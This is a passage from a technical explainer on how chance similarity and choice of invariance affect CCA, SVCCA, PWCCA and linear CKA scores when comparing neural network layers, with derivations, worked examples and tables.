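\bar\rho=\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi c},\qquad \cos\theta=1-2c
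$$

For small c this is close to 0.85√c. Because of the square root, halving the chance level takes four times as many examples, while halving the mean square takes only twice as many.

The table gives all three chance levels for unrelated layers of equal width. The last row is the example with 501 inputs and 300 features.

| Examples per feature, (n − 1)/p | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
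|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1 (for a third of the correlations) |

Simulation results are close to these values. The CCA tutorial *Introduction* compares two sets of 500 noise features on 10,000 datapoints (20 per feature) and reports a mean correlation of 0.191. The 20 largest correlations average 0.41, just under the edge of 0.44. The tutorial also reports a simulation with 100 features on each side, in which the score falls by about 0.1 between 2,000 and 10,000 datapoints, as expected from the table.

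### What the authors of SVCCA and PWCCA advised

The tutorial for Google's SVCCA and PWCCA code, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), recommends ideally having 5 to 10 times as many datapoints as neurons. It also recommends computing a baseline with the same number of datapoints, on data where the correlation should be low, and judging the results against it.

This advice is dated. The code has a 2018 copyright, which predates Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, and its owners archived the repository in January 2023. The recommended ratio was also too low. With five examples per feature, noise has a mean correlation of 0.39 and a largest correlation of 0.80, and even with ten these are 0.27 and 0.60. The advice to compute a baseline holds up much better, because it works at any ratio where the score can still vary.

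A baseline is especially important when comparing scores across layers. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 have 64 channels in their first layers and 512 in their last. If we average each channel over positions and use 10,000 images, the chance level of the mean correlation between two unrelated networks is about 0.07 at the first layer and 0.19 at the last. Late layers therefore score higher by chance, which also affects attempts to match layers by their scores. Comparing two groups of networks at the same layer is safer, because both groups have the same chance level.

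Morcos and colleagues controlled for chance similarity when they tested whether wider networks learn more similar representations. Their networks ranged from a quarter to seven times the standard width, with 128 to 3,584 filters in the final layer. If they had compared all of these filters on 10,000 images, the chance level of the mean squared correlation would have risen from 0.013 for the narrowest network to 0.36 for the widest. They instead compared a random subset of 128 filters from every network, which kept the chance level the same. Their finding that wider networks are more alike is therefore not simply an effect of chance similarity growing with width.

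### SVCCA: the chance level depends on what survives

SVCCA discards low-variance directions of X using only X, and those of Y using only Y, so unrelated layers remain unrelated. The formulas above still apply, with the numbers of retained directions, k₁ and k₂, in place of the widths. The chance level of the mean square becomes the larger of k₁ and k₂, divided by n − 1.

Truncation can greatly reduce chance similarity. In the tutorial's noise experiment, keeping 20 directions out of 500 lowers the mean correlation from 0.191 to 0.035. Truncation can also bring a layer with more features than examples below the threshold, but it may not bring it far below. Suppose two unrelated language models have layers of 4,096 features, and 120 directions are enough to explain 99% of each layer's variance on 200 prompts. The mean squared correlation expected by chance is then 120/199, or 0.60, and at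 least 41 of the 120 correlations are exactly 1.

The usual 99% rule also brings back the dependence on variance that CCA avoids. Consider two layers of 400 neurons recorded on 2,001 inputs. The rule may keep 40 directions in the first layer, if a few strong directions dominate it, and 300 in the second, if its variance is spread more evenly. When each is compared with an unrelated layer that keeps the same number of directions, the chance level is 0.02 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Training can change how evenly variance is spread, so SVCCA's chance level can drift even though the width and inputs stay the same.

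For the same reason, a noise baseline for SVCCA has to keep as many directions as the real layer did. In the tutorial's setting, applying the 99% rule to the noise instead would keep about 490 of the 500 directions, because noise has no weak directions to discard, and the baseline would return to about 0.19.

### PWCCA: same chance level, different weights

In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), Morcos and colleagues compute the weight of each canonical direction of X by taking its dot product with every feature of X and adding up the absolute values. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity get more weight.

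PWCCA's weighting doesn't change the average score of unrelated layers. If Y is Gaussian noise, every direction in X's column space is equally likely to correlate well with it. The directions that do are therefore no more likely than the others to have large weights, so the weighted average has the same expected value as the plain one. In the tutorial's simulation, PWCCA gave 0.192 and the plain mean was 0.191.

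Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in PWCCA turns its weighted average into the regression R². The chance level of this R² is p₂/(n − 1) regardless of how X's variance is spread, which leads to the same conclusion.

The weights do matter when the layers share some directions. Morcos and colleagues built artificial layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 datapoints. The layers shared between 20 and 199 directions, and the rest were independent, weaker noise. With 20 shared directions, 20 canonical correlations equal 1. The other 180 come from noise in the remaining 1,979 dimensions and average about 0.26. The unweighted mean is therefore about 0.33, of which 0.10 comes from the shared directions and 0.23 from chance.

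Morcos and colleagues introduced the weights because they thought the plain mean understates similarity when noise fills most of a layer's directions. That is true if only the strong directions matter. But the layers share a tenth of their directions, and the plain mean is more than three times too high as an estimate of that fraction. PWCCA gives the noise less weight, provided that the shared directions are also the ones with high variance.

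*Introduction* applies all these summaries to two real networks, trained separately to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It compares their second hidden layers, each with 500 neurons, on 10,000 test images.

| Summary | Noise | MNIST networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.191 | 0.407 |
| Mean of the 20 largest correlations | 0.411 | 0.958 |
| SVCCA, 20 directions kept | 0.035 | 0.733 |
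| PWCCA | 0.192 | 0.715 |

The two trained networks score well above noise on every summary, so their similarity is real. But a score means little without its chance level. The trained networks' mean correlation is about 0.41, and pure noise also scores 0.41 on its 20 largest correlations.

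## Which transformations a measure should ignore

CCA fails on layers with more features than examples because it is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. Linear CKA avoids this problem by dropping that invariance. But researchers had reasons for wanting the invariance, and they still disagree about whether a similarity index should have it.

### The case for ignoring every invertible linear map

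Suppose a layer's activations X feed into a next layer that computes σ(XW + β), where W holds the weights, β the offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, the next layer's output is unchanged because XAA⁻¹W = XW. Kornblith and colleagues credit this argument to Raghu and colleagues but reject its conclusion that a measure should ignore invertible linear transformations. The argument also applies to linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to find out what a layer encodes. If a probe can predict a property from X, another probe can predict it from XA.

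Identifiability theory leads to the same invariance from the side of the outputs. It asks which internal differences between two models leave their outputs unchanged. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), consider models that give label y the probability

$$
p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y')\right)}
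$$

Here f(x) is the embedding, the model's final representation of input x, with m features. Each label y has an unembedding g(y), a vector also with m entries. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

Pick a reference label y₀ and subtract its log probability from that of y. The denominators cancel, which leaves f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second model f′, g′ gives the same probabilities everywhere, this quantity is the same in both models. Now choose m labels whose shifted unembeddings g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then

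$$
L^{\mathsf T}f(x)=L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
f(x)=\left(L^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)
$$

The matrix on the right is the same for every input, and it is invertible if the embeddings span all m dimensions. In that case, two models with identical outputs have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. An index that gave them a low similarity score would be measuring a difference that doesn't affect the outputs.

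The result applies only when there are more labels than features. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meets this condition with about 50,000 tokens, but an image classifier with ten classes and 64 final features does not. The result also covers only the final representation, so it does not apply to most comparisons of layers. Nielsen and colleagues call the extension to earlier layers an open problem.

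### When outputs are close but not equal

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so the result is useful only if a similar result holds for models whose outputs are close. Whether it does depends on the measure of closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the loss that most classifiers and language models minimize in training.

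Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations. In their construction, one model has a cluster of embeddings near each label's unembedding. The other has the same clusters in a different order, so both models pick the same top label but rank the other labels differently. As the unembeddings grow longer, both models become almost certain of the top label, so the ranking of the rest hardly affects the divergence. In a simulation with two features, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

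A similar reordering occurred in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The example shows that training can produce such reorderings, but not that it does so when the outputs nearly agree.

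Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, obtain a guarantee from a stricter measure. The logits are the scores f(x)ᵀg(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. Let d² be the mean squared distance between two models' logit vectors, after centering each vector, and let ν be the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m principal directions. Then the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings satisfies

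$$
\bar\rho\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\nu}
$$

Logits of unlikely labels count as much as those of likely ones, so the reordered clusters no longer pass as a small change.

One test of the difference used distillation, which means training a student network to imitate a teacher. One of the datasets, SUB, consists of synthetic bird images labeled with 33 species and 33 attributes, such as the color of the crest. The mean canonical correlation between students and their teachers was 0.42 for students that minimized KL divergence and 0.99 for students that minimized squared logit differences. Their species accuracy was similar, at 93% and 92%. However, linear probes for the attributes reached only 6% accuracy on the KL students, compared with 72% on the logit students, 92% on the teachers and 3% for guessing. In this experiment, the CCA score detected a loss that species accuracy did not show, which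 is good evidence that linear invariance can be useful.

CCA still ignores more than the theory requires. For two models to have identical outputs, the map between their unembeddings must compensate for the map between their embeddings, and CCA on the embeddings alone cannot check this. Nielsen and colleagues construct a model with five labels, then rotate its embeddings by 45 degrees one way and its unembeddings by 45 degrees the other way. The mean canonical correlation between the original and rotated models is 1 for both embeddings and unembeddings, yet the rotated model assigns different labels to the same inputs. Both papers therefore also use measures that treat embeddings and unembeddings together, though neither claims that its measures are right in general.

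### How narrow the layers in these studies are

The distillation experiments avoid the problem of wide layers by using narrow ones. Nielsen and colleagues use 2 features and 7,000 test points for a synthetic dataset, 50 features and 10,000 images for CIFAR-100, and 10 features and about 11,500 images for SUB. CIFAR-100 has the smallest ratio, 200 inputs per feature. At that ratio, unrelated layers have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.06, far below the 0.52 to 0.77 reported between students and teachers on CIFAR-100. The classifiers in the 2025 paper have only two features, so the chance level would be about 0.04 even with 1,000 inputs.

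These scores are therefore trustworthy, but the design is impractical for wide layers. A language model layer with 4,096 features would require about 820,000 independent prompts at 200 inputs per feature.

### The case for ignoring only rotations

Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to the maps that CCA ignores. For example, a linear regression might be trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 on two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a feature's weight by 1 minus half the feature's variance. After 100 steps, practically no error remains for the high-variance feature, but 61% remains for the low-variance one. Stretching the low-variance feature tenfold makes both weights converge equally fast. Rotating the features doesn't affect convergence, because it preserves the variances along the principal directions.

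The solution therefore depends on how the features are scaled if training stops early or the model has more weights than it needs to fit the data. Kornblith and colleagues add that batch normalization, which rescales features during training, probably wouldn't be so popular if scale didn't matter.

They also argue that scale is consistent from one network to another. They colored each CIFAR-10 test image by its position along the first two principal components of one network's layer, then plotted the images along the first two components of the same layer in a network trained from a different random start. The colors formed an orderly pattern. Compared direction by direction, two such networks agreed mainly on the large components. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 features, the networks shared about 10 dimensions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

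The large components dominate the distances between examples, so separately trained networks largely agree on which images are close together. CCA discards these distances, which are also useful for tasks such as style transfer, where software redraws one picture in the style of another.

The argument from training is compatible with the argument that the next layer can undo a linear map. The first concerns how a network learns and what a new layer would learn from its representation, while the second concerns what a finished network computes. A measure can reasonably ignore scale when it is used to test whether two models encode the same linearly readable properties, but not when it is used to test whether they represent the same inputs as similar.

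### The same overlaps with different weights

The disagreement comes down to one set of weights. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal directions of X among the examples, meaning the eigenvectors of its centered Gram matrix, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Each Gram matrix is then a weighted sum of its own directions, K = Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ, and substituting these sums into linear CKA gives the second of the two formulas that Kornblith and colleagues derive:

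$$
R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,
\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}
$$

Here p₁ is the width of the narrower layer. The two sums differ only in the weights λ_i μ_j.

For example, suppose each of two layers has ten directions, one with eigenvalue 100 and nine with eigenvalue 1. The layers share one direction, and all the others are perpendicular. Mean squared CCA is 0.1 whichever direction they share. Linear CKA is 0.999 if the shared direction has eigenvalue 100 in both layers, and 0.0001 if it has eigenvalue 1 in both. Someone who believes that directions with small eigenvalues are mostly noise will prefer CKA, but such a direction can carry a property that the next layer amplifies, and CKA would miss it.

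### What linear CKA fails to ignore

Linear CKA can change a great deal even when the network's function stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed that one can manipulate the score without substantially changing how a network behaves. They also traced the score's sensitivity to outliers to simple shifts of some examples.

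In an extreme example, a layer with 100 features feeds ten outputs through a weight matrix. The layer is recorded on 1,000 inputs, with the variance spread evenly over the 100 directions. At least 90 directions in feature space have no effect on the outputs. Moving one input's activation very far along one of these directions leaves all the outputs unchanged, but makes that input dominate the Gram matrix. For a typical input, the CKA between the original and edited layers falls toward 0.01. Mean squared CCA stays at 0.99 or above, because the edit affects at most one of the 100 dimensions of the column space.

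Rescaling a single neuron can have a similar effect. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and offset by t, its output grows by a factor of t, and dividing its outgoing weights by t cancels the change exactly. For a layer of p uncorrelated features with equal variance, the CKA between the layer before and after this change is

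$$
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{t^2+p-1}{\sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{t^4+p-1}}
$$

With 100 features, doubling one neuron's output gives a CKA of 0.96, and increasing it tenfold gives 0.20. CCA gives 1 in both cases.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that an index can't ignore both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons without ignoring all invertible linear maps. The singular value decomposition writes any such map as a rotation, a rescaling of each axis, and another rotation, so an index that ignores each step ignores the whole map. The theorem therefore applies to this index too.

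Neither invariance matches what a ReLU network can actually absorb:

| Change to a hidden ReLU layer | Can the network's other weights produce and cancel it exactly? | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiplying one neuron by a positive number | Yes | Unchanged | Usually changes |
| A general rotation | No | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A general invertible map | No | Unchanged | Usually changes |

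The next layer could undo a general rotation or a general invertible map, but these maps usually create negative values, which a ReLU layer cannot output. This weakens the argument for linear invariance in hidden layers, though not for final embeddings that have no ReLU.

Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing linear CKA brings the measure closer to the network's real symmetries. The score then ignores reordering and positive rescaling of neurons, but no longer ignores general rotations. However, a neuron that barely responds to anything gets as much weight as the most active one.

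### Keeping the linear map by adding examples

There are several ways to get an informative score while still comparing layers up to a linear map, but only recording more examples leaves CCA unchanged and keeps all of its invariance. For example, using 75,804 tokens in translation networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that mean squared CCA matched the parts of one network to the corresponding parts of another, trained from a different random start, with 88% to 95% accuracy.

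Keeping the mean squared correlation of unrelated layers at about 0.05 requires twenty examples per feature. A layer of 4,096 features therefore requires about 82,000 independent inputs, and a flattened convolutional layer of 16,384 features requires about 328,000, more than five times the whole CIFAR-10 dataset. The researcher also has to choose where the additional inputs come from, because adding a different kind of text or image changes the population the score applies to.

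### Keeping only the top components

Truncation, as in SVCCA, replaces the equal weights in the CCA formula with a weight of 1 for directions above the cutoff and 0 for those below it. A linear map can then change the score by moving a direction across the cutoff. Suppose one feature has 99.5% of a layer's variance and an uncorrelated feature has the remaining 0.5%. The usual 99% rule keeps only the first feature, but if we stretch the second twentyfold, it has about two thirds of the variance and the rule keeps both. SVCCA therefore ignores a linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged, as rotations always do.

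The choice of cutoff can determine the result. In the example with ten directions per layer, the large direction has about 92% of the variance. Suppose the layers share only that direction. A 90% rule keeps it alone, so the mean squared correlation is 1. A 99% rule keeps nine directions, and the mean squared correlation for the same two layers drops to 0.11.

Changing the cutoff may not help either. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on a small convolutional network trained from different random starts, and couldn't tell which layers corresponded with any of them.

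### The canonical ridge

The canonical ridge, a method that Vinod introduced in 1976, replaces the hard cutoff with a gradual one. It looks for weights w on the features of X and z on those of Y that maximize

$$
\frac{(Xw)^{\mathsf T}(Yz)}{\sqrt{\lVert Xw\rVert^2+\kappa_X\lVert w\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert Yz\rVert^2+\kappa_Y\lVert z\rVert^2}}
$$

and then continues with further pairs, as CCA does. The penalties κ_X and κ_Y discourage large weights, which CCA needs in order to exploit directions with little variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that the squared values of this quantity add up to

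$$
S=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,
\qquad
a_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa_X},\quad
b_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa_Y}
$$

A direction whose eigenvalue is far above the penalty has a weight close to 1. If the eigenvalue is far below the penalty, the weight is roughly proportional to the eigenvalue.

S shrinks toward zero as the penalties grow, so it has to be divided by something that shrinks with it. Kornblith and colleagues consider several denominators, which lead to familiar scores at the extremes:

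| Penalties | Divide S by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| κ_X = κ_Y = 0 | Σ a_i b_i | Mean squared CCA |
| κ_Y = 0, κ_X → ∞ | Σ a_i b_i | R² for predicting X from Y |
| κ_X = κ_Y → ∞ | √(Σ a_i²) · √(Σ b_j²) | Linear CKA |

The sum Σ a_i b_i pairs the largest direction of X with the largest of Y, the second largest with the second largest, and so on until every direction of the narrower layer (here X) has a partner. The three scores have different denominators, so they are not three settings of one index. If the layers have equal widths, though, the denominator in the last row also gives mean squared CCA at zero penalty, so changing a single penalty κ can move the score from CCA to CKA.

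In the example where two layers share only their large direction, this version gives 0.10 at κ = 0, 0.30 at κ = 1, and 0.92 at κ = 10, and it approaches 0.999 as κ grows. The same two layers can therefore look almost unrelated or almost identical, depending on which κ the researcher chooses.

The canonical ridge is still invariant to rotations, but not to stretching. With a fixed κ, it even depends on overall scale, since doubling X has the same effect as dividing κ_X by four. Setting the penalty as a fraction of the layer's total variance removes the dependence on overall scale, but the analyst still has to choose the fraction.

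One could choose the penalty by cross-validation, testing which penalty gives the best predictions on new examples. Kornblith and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and makes the score depend on the sample size. They also note that choosing the penalty this way gives a better map between the networks but makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

### Scoring a fitted map on new examples

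One can also keep the fitting rule and measure the fit on held-out examples. The researcher fits a matrix B that predicts X from Y on some of the examples, then calculates the share of variance in X that B explains on the rest. A matrix that fits only noise predicts the held-out examples poorly.

If ordinary least squares is fitted on more examples than features, the held-out score, like the in-sample R², is invariant to invertible linear maps of Y. In wider layers, researchers usually choose the map with the smallest weights, which removes this invariance. A ridge penalty removes it at any width. The researcher also has to choose how to split the examples and which layer predicts the other.

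Chance no longer inflates this score, but a small sample now pushes it down. For Gaussian data, a map that least squares fits on n examples with p predicting features has an expected error on new examples of

$$
\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}
$$

times the error of the best possible linear map. With 1,000 fitting examples and 100 features, this factor is about 1.11. Two unrelated layers then get an R² of about −0.11, which nobody would mistake for similarity. If the best possible map explains 80% of the variance, the expected score is 0.78, close to the truth.

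With 900 features the factor is about 10.2. Even if the best possible map still explains 80%, the expected score is about −1.04, worse than predicting the average activation for every input. The wider layer would look unrelated to X, although its features predict X just as well as the narrower layer's. A ridge penalty greatly reduces this drop in the score, but the researcher must again choose κ, and the score still tends to rise with more examples.

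## Chance similarity in CKA and other measures of geometry

The theorem doesn't apply to linear CKA, but the diagonal of the Gram matrix still makes its chance level rise toward 1 as layers get wider. This is why Tang and colleagues obtained a score of 0.976 from two unrelated random matrices.

### Every example resembles itself

The numerator of linear CKA sums the products of matching entries in the two centered Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's representation with itself. This is a sum of squares, so it is positive in every layer and large when the layer is wide.

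In a layer of p independent noise features with mean 0 and variance 1, each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size is √p. With 10,000 features, the diagonal entries are about 10,000 and the off-diagonal entries are about 100 in size. An unrelated noise layer has the same pattern. When we multiply the two matrices entry by entry and sum the results, the off-diagonal products mostly cancel, while the n diagonal products are all positive and add up.

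The off-diagonal entries are small but numerous. Their squares add up to roughly n²p, compared with np² for the diagonal, so the two sums are about equal when p = n. In wider layers, the diagonal's sum is larger.

If p grows while n stays fixed, the centered Gram matrix divided by p approaches the centering matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Gröger and colleagues use the law of large numbers to prove this for Gaussian features. Both layers' matrices approach this same limit, so their CKA approaches 1. This happens because every pair of inputs in very wide noise is at a squared distance of about 2p. Three inputs therefore form a nearly equilateral triangle and four form a nearly regular tetrahedron, and the shape is the same in both layers however we label the corners.

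### The chance level for isotropic noise

Isotropic Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction. For two layers of such noise, with widths p₁ and p₂, we can calculate the chance level of CKA by counting entries in its feature-side formula, ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Centering leaves n − 1 independent dimensions. Each of the p₁p₂ entries of YᵀX is therefore a sum of n − 1 independent products, and its average square is n − 1. The same holds for the p₁(p₁ − 1) off-diagonal entries of XᵀX. Its p₁ diagonal entries are sums of n − 1 squares, and their average square is (n − 1)(n + 1). Adding these up gives

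$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2=(n-1)\,p_1p_2,
\qquad
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2=(n-1)\,p_1\,(n+p_1)
$$

and dividing gives the chance level

$$
\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1\,p_2}{(n+p_1)(n+p_2)}}
$$

The result is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages, but the error is small because sums over this many entries vary little. For two layers of equal width p, the result simplifies to p/(n + p). With 200 rows and 8,192 columns, that is 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues found.

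Murphy and colleagues quote a slightly different approximation from Smilde and colleagues, who studied the same coefficient for biological data:

$$
\frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\left(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\right)\left(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\right)}}
=\sqrt{\frac{p_1\,p_2}{(n+1+p_1)(n+1+p_2)}}
$$

The only difference is n + 1 in place of n, and the same count gives n + 1 for uncentered data. At 200 examples and 200 features, the two formulas give 0.499 and 0.500.

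Unrelated features can produce a high CKA score even though each correlation between them is small, because the score depends on the sum of the squared correlations. Comparing two layers with 4,096 features each adds up nearly 17 million of them. Gröger and colleagues prove that for unrelated features of unit variance, the squared covariances add up to p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. With 1,000 examples, that is about 16,800. Dividing by the corresponding sum for one layer compared with itself, about 20,900, gives a chance level of 0.80.

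The chance level of CKA depends on the widths of both layers, whereas that of mean squared CCA depends only on the wider layer's width. With 1,000 examples, two layers of 50 features each have a chance CKA of 0.05. If one of them is replaced by an extremely wide isotropic layer, chance CKA rises to at most 0.22, because the remaining narrow layer limits it by a factor of √(50/1,050).

### Width also inflates real similarity

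The same effect also raises the score of layers that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct two isotropic layers of equal width, X and Y, by mixing a shared signal with separate noise, so that each feature of X has correlation ρ with its counterpart in Y. Linear CKA would be ρ² with unlimited examples, but with a fixed number it approaches 1 as the width grows.

We can also work out what happens at intermediate widths. Y equals ρX plus unrelated noise with variance 1 − ρ². The first part contributes ρ² to the score, and the second contributes the usual chance level in proportion to its variance:

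$$
\mathrm{CKA}\approx\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{p}{n+p}
$$

The table compares unrelated layers with layers whose true CKA is 0.25.

| Width | Unrelated layers | Related layers, true CKA 0.25 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| n/2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| n | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2n | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 10n | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

A CKA score of 0.50 could come from related layers with half as many features as examples, or from pure noise with as many features as examples. When there are ten times as many features as examples, real similarity raises the score only 0.02 above what noise would produce.

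Statisticians had seen this narrow range in the RV coefficient, their name for linear CKA. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation by Smilde and colleagues in which the coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the correlation between two sets of variables increased from zero.

### Effective dimension replaces width

In real activations, a few directions usually have most of the variance, so the chance level can be much lower than it would be for isotropic activations of the same width.

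There is an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling the rows of Y. Shuffling rearranges the entries of the Gram matrix L without changing its norm, so we only need to average the numerator. As with the projection matrix in CCA, averaging L over all shuffles gives a multiple of the centering matrix. The multiple is tr L/(n − 1), where the trace tr L is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying it entry by entry with K and adding up gives tr K · tr L/(n − 1), so

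$$
\text{average CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L}{(n-1)\,\lVert K\rVert_F\lVert L\rVert_F}
=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1},
\qquad
\gamma_X=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}
$$

Here λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of K, and γ_Y is the same quantity for L. Josse and Holmes credit the formula to a 1995 paper by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues, published more than two decades before CKA became popular for comparing neural networks.

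The quantity γ is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. Ten directions with equal variance give a γ of 10. If one direction has eigenvalue 100 and nine have eigenvalue 1, γ is 1.19. Since γ can't exceed the rank, it is at most n − 1 for centered data.

The formula holds for any two datasets, whatever their distributions. The two small layers at the start, recorded on three inputs, have participation ratios of 1.92 and 1.6. Their geometric mean is 1.75, and dividing it by 2 gives 0.88, the average we found by trying all six pairings.

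Isotropic Gaussian noise has a γ of about (n − 1)p/(n + p), and putting this into the exact formula gives the chance level derived above. For example, with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 isotropic features, γ is about 803 and the chance level is 0.80. For two layers of the same width whose variance is concentrated enough that γ is 30, the chance level is 30/999, or about 0.03. The width and the number of examples are therefore not enough to determine the chance level.

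The chance level of CCA, unlike that of CKA, does not depend on how the variance is spread across features. Suppose two layers each have 300 uncorrelated features, one of which carries 99.9% of the layer's variance. With 501 inputs, the chance level is 0.60 for mean squared CCA but only 0.002 for linear CKA.

That low value depends on the preprocessing. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation gives all 300 features equal variance and raises the chance level of CKA from 0.002 to 0.37. Josse and Holmes likewise say that one must know how the data were preprocessed before interpreting the coefficient.

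An experiment by Gröger and colleagues suggests that the participation ratio of trained networks grows with width. They compared vision transformers of different widths from two families, always on the same 1,024 images. The threshold that shuffled pairings exceed only 5% of the time rose with the combined width of the two layers, with a correlation of 0.88. Since the number of images was fixed, the extra width, or something that came with it such as a flatter spread of variance, must have raised the threshold.

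### How much chance scores vary

A high chance level does not mean that chance scores vary widely. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact First Moments of the RV Coefficient by Invariant Orthogonal Integration*, rotates one dataset at random relative to the other instead of shuffling its rows. The average is the same as for shuffling, and the variance is

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{CKA})=\frac{2\,(n-1-\gamma_X)(n-1-\gamma_Y)}{(n-2)(n-1)^2(n+1)}
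$$

With 1,000 inputs and a γ of 30 in both layers, chance scores have an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. For the isotropic layers with 4,096 features, the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.0003. A score of 0.81 between two such layers would therefore be more than 20 standard deviations above the chance average, even though it looks like a chance score.

If one layer's γ reaches its maximum of n − 1, the variance is zero and the score depends only on the other layer's γ. The score is then √(γ/(n − 1)), regardless of how the two layers are related. Whitening a wide layer raises its γ to this maximum.

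The distribution of chance scores can be skewed. Bavaud shows that its skewness is proportional to the product of the skewness of the two sets of eigenvalues. When a few directions dominate both layers, most random pairings score below the average and a few score far above it. A threshold of two standard deviations, which would be reasonable for a normal distribution, then gives too many false positives.

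### One fixed matrix and one that grows

Murphy and colleagues used random matrices to test how width affects CKA. They drew a 1,024 × 1,024 reference matrix from a standard normal distribution and compared it with independent random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA was highly sensitive to the number of columns. Debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, correctly indicated no similarity.

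The formula gives the expected scores:

| Columns in the second matrix | Expected CKA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 250,000 | 0.71 |

The scores level off at √(1,024/2,048), or 0.707, because the reference matrix never gets wider. Half of the squared norm of its Gram matrix remains off the diagonal, and nothing in the second matrix matches that half. Murphy and colleagues write in their abstract that independent random data can drive uncorrected CKA to its maximum value. That is true when both matrices become much wider than the number of examples, but in this design only one does.

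The difference matters when comparing a fixed set of brain measurements with network layers of increasing width. Even for noise, the scores level off as width increases, at a height that depends only on the participation ratio of the brain data and the number of stimuli. A plateau in the scores of wide layers therefore does not show by itself that they have reached the highest similarity the brain data allow.

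### Real brain data, random data and shuffled data

The same paper compares two image networks with three versions of brain recordings: one with the images in their original order, one with the rows shuffled, and one replaced by a matrix of random numbers of the same shape.

Even with random data, the size of a brain region affects the score. In the functional MRI data, which cover 720 images, the primary visual cortex has 997 measured locations on average, and a region in the left hemisphere that responds strongly to faces has 112. Suppose we replace both regions with isotropic noise and compare them with the same network layer. The layer contributes equally to the chance level in both cases, but the regions contribute √(997/(997 + 720)) = 0.76 and √(112/(112 + 720)) = 0.37. Noise the size of the visual cortex would therefore look about twice as similar to the network as noise the size of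 the face region.

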